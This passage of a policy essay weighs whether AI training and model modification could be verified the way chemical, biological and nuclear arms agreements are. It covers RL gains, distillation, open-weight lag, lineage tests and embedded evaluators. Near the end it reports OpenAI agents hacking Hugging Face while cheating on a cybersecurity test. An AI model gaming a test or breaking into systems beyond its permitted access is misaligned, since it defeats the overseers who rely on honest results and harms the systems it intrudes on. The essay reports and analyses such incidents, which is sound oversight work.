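1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts has a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60 percent, the model seems to have learned something new, though it already had the ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) calls this kind of gain an efficiency improvement, and reserves "capability expansion" for cases where the trained model solves a problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts.

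Most of the small experiments find efficiency improvements. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved 23.5 percent of them on a single random attempt, and all 29 within 64 attempts. The problems were easy and had short answers, so some successes may have been lucky guesses.

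*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar test on a model with 14 billion weights. RL raised the success rate on single attempts by 2.1 percentage points, but with 64 attempts the original model solved more problems than the trained one. RL had made the model more consistent and less varied. The test used only 30 problems, so a single problem changes a score by over three points. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies that found that the effect of RL is concentrated in a few tokens where the model chooses between approaches. This also suggests that RL mainly changes which existing methods a model uses.

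Other experiments suggest that RL can give a model new abilities. *KARL* (2026) applied RL to GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, to make it better at finding and combining information. The trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with 16. This is a large gain, but it doesn't prove that the ability was new. Raising the success rate per attempt from 5 to 35 percent would have the same effect, since 16 attempts at 5 percent and two at 35 percent both have a little over a 50 percent chance of producing at least one success. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found three competition problems that only its trained model solved. The original model assigned very low probability to the successful solutions, which is better evidence of a new ability, though only from three problems.

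Both results fit the view in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that the outcome depends on the starting model. RL makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and may add something near the limit of its ability. If the model never succeeds at a task, RL has nothing to reinforce. In such cases, according to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), whoever is modifying the model has to supply new information, tools or ways of learning.

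A treaty inspector can't assume that efficiency improvements are harmless. Someone trying to break into a computer network can run an unmodified model 64 times and use a program to test which attempts work, so the improvement saves little more than money. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would have to test each answer in a laboratory, which might take weeks, so a model that is right the first time would be far more useful to them, even if the original could eventually have produced the same answer.

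### When modification is as large as training

The possible gain from modifying a model also depends on the budget, and developers have been spending much more on RL. *How well does RL scale*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that RL raised the total training cost of the first reasoning models by only about 1 percent. For its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, DeepSeek used more than 10 percent as much compute on post-training as on pre-training.

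Cursor went much further. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.5 on a large body of text, mostly program code, and then using RL on realistic programming tasks. A Cursor employee said that about a quarter of the training came from the original model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor built the next version on the same original, and its *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85 percent of the compute went into additional training and RL.

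Cursor has not said how much compute that was. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that training was the other 15 percent, the modification took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch's estimate for the whole training of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading Anthropic model of early 2025.

| Job | Compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 3 × 10²⁰ | 200 |
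| RL on a billion tokens | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1,100 |
| Post-training of DeepSeek-V3.2 (at least) | 4 × 10²³ | 1.2 million |
| Modification of Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 23 million |
| Frontier run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million |

The chip-hours are based on chips running at 10 percent of peak speed in the second and third rows and 40 percent in the others. At those speeds, a modification like Composer 2.5 would take about 9,500 H100s for 100 days and draw 13 MW, enough power to give satellites a reasonable chance of finding the site. It would also break a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP if the limit covered further training as well as new models.

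Cursor's results suggest that the spending improved more than consistency. During RL on Composer 2, the average score and the best score over several attempts both rose, whereas in the small experiments more consistency tended to come with less variety. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for programming assistants, almost the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but well behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 82.7 percent. Cursor published these figures itself, and they cover only programming.

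To see how the two stages were related, Cursor also gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of extra training on code, followed by identical RL. The copies that predicted code better before RL also did better after it. New material therefore seems to matter as well as practice, which fits the argument about missing information.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examined how best to divide a fixed training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). For a tiny model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5 percent with a small budget to 32 percent with a larger one. RL on a poorly trained model was mostly wasted.

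The newsletter SemiAnalysis claims in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI used the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, for all its flagship models from o1 to the GPT-5 series. If so, 18 months of progress at a leading company came from post-training alone, and an agreement that covered only pre-training would have missed all of it. OpenAI has not confirmed the claim.

Besides chips, RL requires many tasks with reliable scoring, which developers call environments. Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that in 2025 Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. A small group might rent enough chips for a few thousand dollars but still lack suitable environments. This resembles Ouagrham-Gormley's point that skill limits biological weapons programmes more than equipment does. The need for environments is a weaker barrier for tasks like finding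 security holes, where a computer can check the answers, than for laboratory work.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation lets a modifier avoid some of this expense. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. Training a student model with 32 billion weights on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or less than three days on one server with eight H100s. DeepSeek-R1 also has to generate the text, which would take about nine days at 5,000 tokens a second.

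The student models did well for their size. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 28.9 percent. All of them started as finished open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the few days of training built on Alibaba's much larger effort.

The survey of RL cites evidence that distillation from a stronger teacher model, unlike most RL, increases the number of problems a student model can solve even when it is allowed many attempts at each. Distillation can therefore add an ability with little compute, as long as another model already has that ability. By itself, it can help a model catch up with the strongest models, but surpassing them takes other methods.

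Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold if the aim is broad ability, and by more if the aim is narrow. It adds that distilled models may do well on particular tests but worse elsewhere, and that small ones lose much of the teacher model's knowledge. These weaknesses might not matter to a violator who wanted help with only one kind of weapon.

Distillation is easier to notice when the teacher is a closed model, because its developer can see who is asking for millions of answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and Epoch says that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. If the teacher is an open-weight model, a violator can do everything on its own machines, where the teacher's developer can't see it.

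### How far open models trail

People can only modify models whose weights they can get, so what they can build depends heavily on how good the best open-weight models are. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own comparison of hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

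AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

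| Measure | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch's index of hacking ability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The last two figures come from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's collection of research on the subject. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI also warns that its result does not predict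 whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

A few months can also make a large difference in ability when frontier models improve quickly. The average gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Still, a lag this short limits what control over frontier training can achieve. If inspectors supervised every frontier run perfectly and every closed developer kept its weights safe, somebody would still publish comparable weights for others to modify in less than a year at the recent pace. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the closed models for a few months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

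An agreement could extend this period by restricting the publication of weights, or by applying its compute limit to developers of open models too. But these developers might stay under the limit. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.5 scores about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out more than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5. It calls the Grok figure speculative and suspects that the model was inefficient for its size. If the estimates are roughly right, though, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped Grok 4 and allowed Kimi K2.5.

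Open models could fall further behind closed ones if closed developers offer their best models only to selected customers, since other developers would have fewer outputs to learn from, or if the companies that now publish weights stop. If all frontier training ended, open models could catch up with the last closed ones and might then stall too. Governments have so far paid more attention to closed models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risks, but it does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

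### Tracing a model to its parent

Inspectors who find a modified model may want to know which model it came from, much as the FBI wanted to know which flask the anthrax spores came from. A modified model keeps most of its parent's numerical patterns, and inspectors can look for them with several tests.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tests whether weights alone are enough to show that two models are related. The method first removes the patterns that training produces in any model of the same design, then compares what is left. The paper measures success by the chance that a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated pair, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The result was 1 for small models, including descendants that had been fine-tuned, compressed or stripped of some weights. The method also correctly sorted ten public models of the LLaMA-2 type into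 three relatives and seven unrelated models. It works only on models with compatible designs.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses a simpler clue, the spread of the weights in each layer, which is meant to survive extensive further training.

Inspectors without access to the weights must rely on a model's behaviour, which is less informative. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the next tokens to which models assign the highest probability. It scores 0.859, meaning that an unrelated pair looks more alike than a related one about one time in seven. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a more rigorous statistical test of whether one model was trained independently of another, but it requires at least part of the original developer's training data in the right order, which many developers would refuse to disclose.

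Other work tries to reconstruct whole family trees of models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) relies on the expectation that when a model becomes better at predicting the texts used to fine-tune it, its descendants inherit the improvement. One purpose is to let a company check that a model fine-tuned by a contractor descends from the right one.

Ancestry tests could help a closed developer prove that a rival's model descends from stolen weights. They are much less informative for an open-weight model. Only a few laboratories had spores from the flask that the FBI identified, so a match narrowed the search considerably, but anyone who has downloaded Kimi K2.5 could have made a model that matches it. Identifying the original model also doesn't show what the modification was for.

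Distillation defeats the test based on weights, because the student learns to imitate the teacher's behaviour without copying any of its weights. Thakur and Khoury's method correctly classes such a student as unrelated to its teacher. A violator could therefore distil a stolen model into a different, open-weight model, with some loss of ability, and inspectors who examined the weights would trace the result to the open-weight model, which anyone may legally use.

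## Which of the two AI resembles: the arguments compared

The table grades four activities by how much each feature helps an inspector. The grades assume that each activity is on a scale that would worry another government: a battlefield stockpile of chemical agent, a few kilograms of biological agent, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a small fine-tuning job on a released model.

| | Chemical production | Biological production | Frontier training | Downstream modification |
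|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum covert size | Good: a factory and tonnes of raw material | Poor: one small building | Good: 40,000 chips and 55 MW for a year | Poor: one or two servers |
| Number of sites | Fair: thousands of plants | Poor: perhaps tens of thousands in the United States alone | Good: at least 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023 | Poor: any office, or a rented server |
| Countable inputs | Good: production uses up precursors | Fair: growth medium, if imported | Fair: chips have serial numbers, but owners can reuse them | Poor: too few chips to stand out |
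| Self-copying | Good: none | Poor: cultures multiply | Fair: nobody can copy a chip, but anyone can copy finished weights | Poor: the starting weights copy freely |
| Usefulness of samples | Good: nerve agents have few innocent explanations | Fair: they identify the organism, rarely its purpose | Fair: saved weights could identify a run, but the methods are largely untested | Poor: they reveal the parent model at best |
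| Trade secrets exposed | Fair: mostly mature processes | Poor: recent research and proprietary strains | Poor: recent methods and data | Poor: companies' own data |

Frontier training is at least as easy to inspect as chemistry in the size and number of its sites, and harder in every other respect. Downstream modification is never easier to inspect than biology, and in two rows it is harder. For example, even Iraq's biological programme had to import growth medium. Scale matters as much as the field, though. The laboratory that made Aum Shinrikyo's five litres of sarin was as easy to hide as a biological one, and a modification as large as Cursor's Composer 2.5 should be grouped with frontier training.

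Adding up the grades would be misleading, because a cheater needs only one weak spot. The rows also differ in political weight. In Vaynman and Volpe's account, trade secrets were the main reason that chemistry got inspectors and biology did not.

### The forecast of a dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone, where inspection is both necessary and too revealing. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, because any sign of what a system is for lies deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. States would refuse, since even a limited view of an algorithm might reveal information about other weapons or products that use it. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem to remain even after governments better understand what AI can do.

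Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix seems to support the forecast, since it grades both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. But they call this a "quick coding", made to illustrate technologies they had left out of their data, such as components and means of production, which are not weapons in themselves. They also warn that counting these cases would overstate the effect of technology, because states had little to gain from limiting them. The lack of any treaty on computers is therefore weak evidence that such a treaty is impossible.

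The forecast also concerns military AI systems and their algorithms, whereas most verification proposals concern the computing that produces a model. Vaynman and Volpe assess a weapon together with the means of producing it. For nuclear weapons, those means are enrichment plants, and states accept intrusive inspection of them partly because nuclear technology is expensive and has few uses. A frontier training site is also expensive, and few companies own one, but its models can end up in almost any office, laboratory or army. A negotiator could reasonably rate the site's integration as low and the model's as high.

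For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they possess. An agreement might forbid using AI to attack power grids, for example, without forbidding models that could do it. Other states would watch for attacks and would not need to see any code. But as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, those states could respond only after the damage was done.

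The Geneva Protocol of 1925 regulated states' behaviour by banning the use of chemical weapons in war, but it did not ban their production or possession. A ban on possession, with inspectors, followed only in the 1990s. A rule on behaviour makes most sense where victims can identify the attacker and recover from the attack. It offers much less protection against an AI model that helps someone release a pathogen.

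### Between missile silos and fermenters

Daley writes in War on the Rocks that frontier compute "sits uneasily between the cases", meaning missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Chemistry would also fall somewhere between the two, because its factories are recognisable but their products are ambiguous.

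A training cluster resembles a silo because it is a large installation that needs a lot of power and cooling, and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain. It is also like a fermenter, since the same machines may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check that a run stayed under a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work.

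Daley's main claim is that progress on one verification problem can make another worse. This makes his position more pessimistic than the phrase about AI sitting between the two cases suggests. He doubts that anyone can settle on a moderate level of inspection and keep it there, even though moderately intrusive inspections might be what a technology halfway between silos and fermenters needs.

### What nuclear inspections suggest

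Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He reviewed the treaties that keep countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, the American and Soviet (later Russian) limits on missiles and bombers, and the bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure, and it detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems failed, most notably by missing undeclared nuclear facilities.

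Baker then takes the likely objections to checking AI chips and asks whether states have accepted something comparable in the nuclear field:

- Governments may not want to reveal where their data centers are, but nearly all states disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the two superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.
- Inspections cost money and interrupt work, but his rough calculations put these costs at or below those of nuclear inspections, provided that the rules cover only compute-intensive work in data centers.
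- No inspectorate for AI exists, but the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers applied inspections to intermediate-range missiles before they applied them to long-range ones.

He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that states have already managed. This preparation includes developing secure ways to check chips without exposing data, and starting a limited inspection system that governments could expand quickly. He covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, so his argument does not extend to most downstream modification.

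In one respect, the comparison with nuclear inspection makes AI look easier to inspect than it is. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which are rare and radioactive, and getting them in a form usable in weapons is the hardest step in making a bomb. AI chips come from few factories, but there are more than 20 million of them, they emit nothing distinctive, and most do ordinary commercial work. A record of no known failures also doesn't rule out undiscovered ones.

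Some nuclear inspection methods, however, suit AI well. At three current or former missile assembly sites, the superpowers posted monitors who lived nearby and checked anything leaving the plant that was large enough to hold a banned missile, without going inside. Inspectors could check for chips leaving a data center in the same way, and they would learn little about the work there. They could not catch the theft of model weights this way, because a file can leave through a cable.

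Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verification of many agreements is likely to be feasible even if governments need it very soon, given substantial political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. A network of servers could help by estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response.

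Their argument also depends on chips being concentrated in a few countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. They point out that export controls help maintain this concentration. But the main target of American controls is China, and any serious agreement would need China to take part.

Baker is optimistic and Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic, but they disagree less than they seem to, because both sides accept that governments will resist letting inspectors read their code. Baker, like Scher and Thiergart, hopes that new technology can confirm compliance without showing the code to anyone, which is also the aim of what Daley calls filterability. This has not yet worked outside small experiments, but if it works against a hostile state, it would remove an important reason for placing compute in the dead zone.

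### How much is politics?

Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both work on nuclear weapons policy, think technology gets too much of the blame for weak verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), they argue that the available methods limited what nuclear inspectors could do, but that the main obstacles were political. They expect the same with AI.

They also complain that people who borrow from the nuclear example mix up two jobs. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, while arms control inspectors check whether states are keeping to negotiated limits on weapons. Verifying an AI agreement that covered only commercial data centers would resemble the IAEA's work. An agreement that also covered military computing would take inspectors into sites that governments guard much more closely, so success at inspecting commercial data centers would be poor evidence that military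 inspections would work.

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports Panda and McKeon's emphasis on politics, since American policy on inspections changed twice between 1991 and 2001 while the technical difficulty stayed much the same. But Vaynman and Volpe suggest that politics may matter most when a technology is easy to inspect, and less when dual use is the biggest obstacle. Panda and McKeon reason from a field with radioactive materials and large missiles, which are relatively easy to inspect, so politics would naturally account for most of the remaining difficulty there.

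Biology is harder to interpret because each side could cite the technical problems in support of what it already wanted. A government that dislikes inspections can refuse them more easily if the methods are weak. Better methods for inspecting AI would remove one respectable reason for refusing, though they would not make governments willing to negotiate.

### The case that AI resembles neither

The chemical and biological treaties ban weapons that industry does not sell. A pesticide company loses nothing when governments ban sarin, and a vaccine company has no market for weaponised anthrax. A limit on frontier training would restrict the main product that AI companies make and their customers want, so the companies and their governments would have a reason to resist it even if inspections were cheap and exposed no secrets.

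The compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling, whereas chemical thresholds stay valid for decades. War on the Rocks treats this as a different problem from hiding a cluster or splitting a run between countries, because a developer might obey a compute limit exactly, pass a flawless inspection, and still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

In Daley's account, AI is what the agreement restricts, a tool for monitoring compliance, and a means of getting around the agreement. Unlike a chemical or microbe, an AI system might also be designed to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

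AI may be dangerous even when no one is violating an agreement. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes this and similar incidents at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, because it arose much earlier in development. An inspector looking for secret weapons work might find nothing wrong at a company whose models are out of control.

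This last point separates AI from the other fields less than it seems, because the anthrax that killed people in Sverdlovsk also escaped without anyone intending it. The difference is that the spores came from a military facility and could not choose a target.

These arguments are convincing on why states might want an agreement and what it should say, but they have less bearing on whether inspectors could check it. An inspector can count chips without knowing whether the danger is a hostile government or a careless company, or whether customers would miss the banned model. The exception is the argument that training is becoming more efficient, because this keeps shrinking the sites that inspectors have to find.

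### Counting compute or judging its purpose

Concentration makes frontier training easier to watch, because an inspectorate could visit every very large data center, but it does not reveal what any of them is for. In a 1967 document quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, an American official similarly wrote that governments could often find nuclear plants on their own but usually could not tell what went on inside without an inspection.

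After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had to judge what factories and machines were for. The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms manufacture, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods, and Germany argued that it needed them to pay reparations. The inspectors had instructions to separate general machinery from machines meant specifically for war material. Vaynman and Volpe report that this was difficult because many machines could serve either use. The firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work.

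The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 avoids much of this difficulty. It forbids most members to acquire nuclear weapons but lets them produce nuclear material for reactors, as long as the IAEA can account for it. Inspectors mainly need to know how much material there is and whether any is missing, so they do not have to infer a government's intentions from its equipment.

A limit on training compute would work in a similar way. If an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would need to establish how many chips a site had and how long the chips ran for each model, but not whether the model was meant for a hospital or an army. A ban on training AI for cyberattacks would leave inspectors with the Versailles problem, because a model that finds security holes can be used to repair them as well as to exploit them.

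A compute limit is a simpler rule, but it fits the danger less well. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would forbid a larger run meant to discover medicines, yet allow someone to fine-tune a released model with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to get help with a pathogen. The chemical treaty strikes a better compromise between simplicity and fit, because finding a Schedule 1 chemical such as sarin in an undeclared plant is strong evidence of purpose, while no amount of compute is.

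Negotiators could make a poor fit less harmful by requiring states to declare large training runs without banning them, as in the agreement Daley describes. A company training a medical model would give up some secrecy but could still build the model, and inspectors would still only have to measure compute. The comparison with chemistry is therefore fairly good for limits and declarations based on quantity, but poor for a ban based on purpose.

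### Fresh secrets and invited outsiders

AI companies have much the same reasons for secrecy as the biotechnology firms of 2001. Their research is recent, and competitors would gain from seeing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what may be too commercially sensitive to publish. Treaty inspectors would need that information to check a limit on training.

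In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside evaluation.

Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would pay for the work directly. The choice was awkward because the two companies already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

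On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports, though it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, including customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

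In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, such fear would weaken interviews and whistleblowing, two of the few verification methods that are ready to use.

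OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, the assessors can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR's two assessments focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

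The pilots are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* announces a six-week pilot in which a Transluce team reviews OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

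Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

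Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four organisations but agrees that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House accord, and he finds this plausible. The accord asked for less than Altman had promised.

Even so, the evaluators may see more than chemical inspectors do. An OPCW team looks at a reactor from the outside, while OpenAI's assessors may read source code. Anthropic's right to remove details of a model's architecture resembles managed access. METR has the right to describe the removals, which gives readers some protection if Anthropic removes too much. These arrangements weaken the claim that AI companies cannot show their work to any outsider without ruinous losses.

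These outside evaluations are much weaker evidence that the companies would accept treaty inspectors. The companies chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms, whereas treaty inspectors could come from a rival country. The evaluators also study how models behave and how well the safeguards work, while a treaty inspector would have to account for the company's compute. A company might show METR a training run and still refuse to tell a Chinese official how many chips it used.

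The closest historical parallel to AI inspection pilots is probably the trial visits that governments arranged before the chemical and biological negotiations ended. In both fields, volunteer hosts showed that they could admit inspectors without exposing everything, but only chemistry ended up with an inspectorate. Pilots are therefore a poor guide to what AI companies will do next.

The incentives to accept inspections are mixed. Scandals over exports to Iraq and Libya gave honest chemical companies a reason to want inspections, and the Hugging Face incident may give AI companies a similar reason. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control. But chemical plants already had domestic inspectors, and countries that stayed out of the treaty risked losing trade. AI companies have a voluntary accord and no agreed way to pay for evaluators.

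West Germany's experience suggests that concerns about secrecy need not rule out inspections. In 1967 its officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on German nuclear companies. According to Vaynman and Volpe, they also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. Inspections of an AI company might bring a similar security benefit to its government, though not to the company itself.

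### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the governments whose agreement would matter most, have begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

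A dialogue sets no limit for inspectors to check, and a channel for reporting incidents depends on what each government chooses to report. The information exchange that members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed on in 1986 also depended on what governments chose to report, and most members took part only irregularly. A channel between two governments should be easier to maintain, since each would notice at once if the other stopped reporting.

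The talks could also be a place to test verification methods before anyone negotiates a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union held two Joint Verification Experiments to try out ways of measuring nuclear explosions. Panda and McKeon want technical preparation to begin even while an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. For AI, these experts could start with chip counts and power meters, which reveal the least about a company's work.
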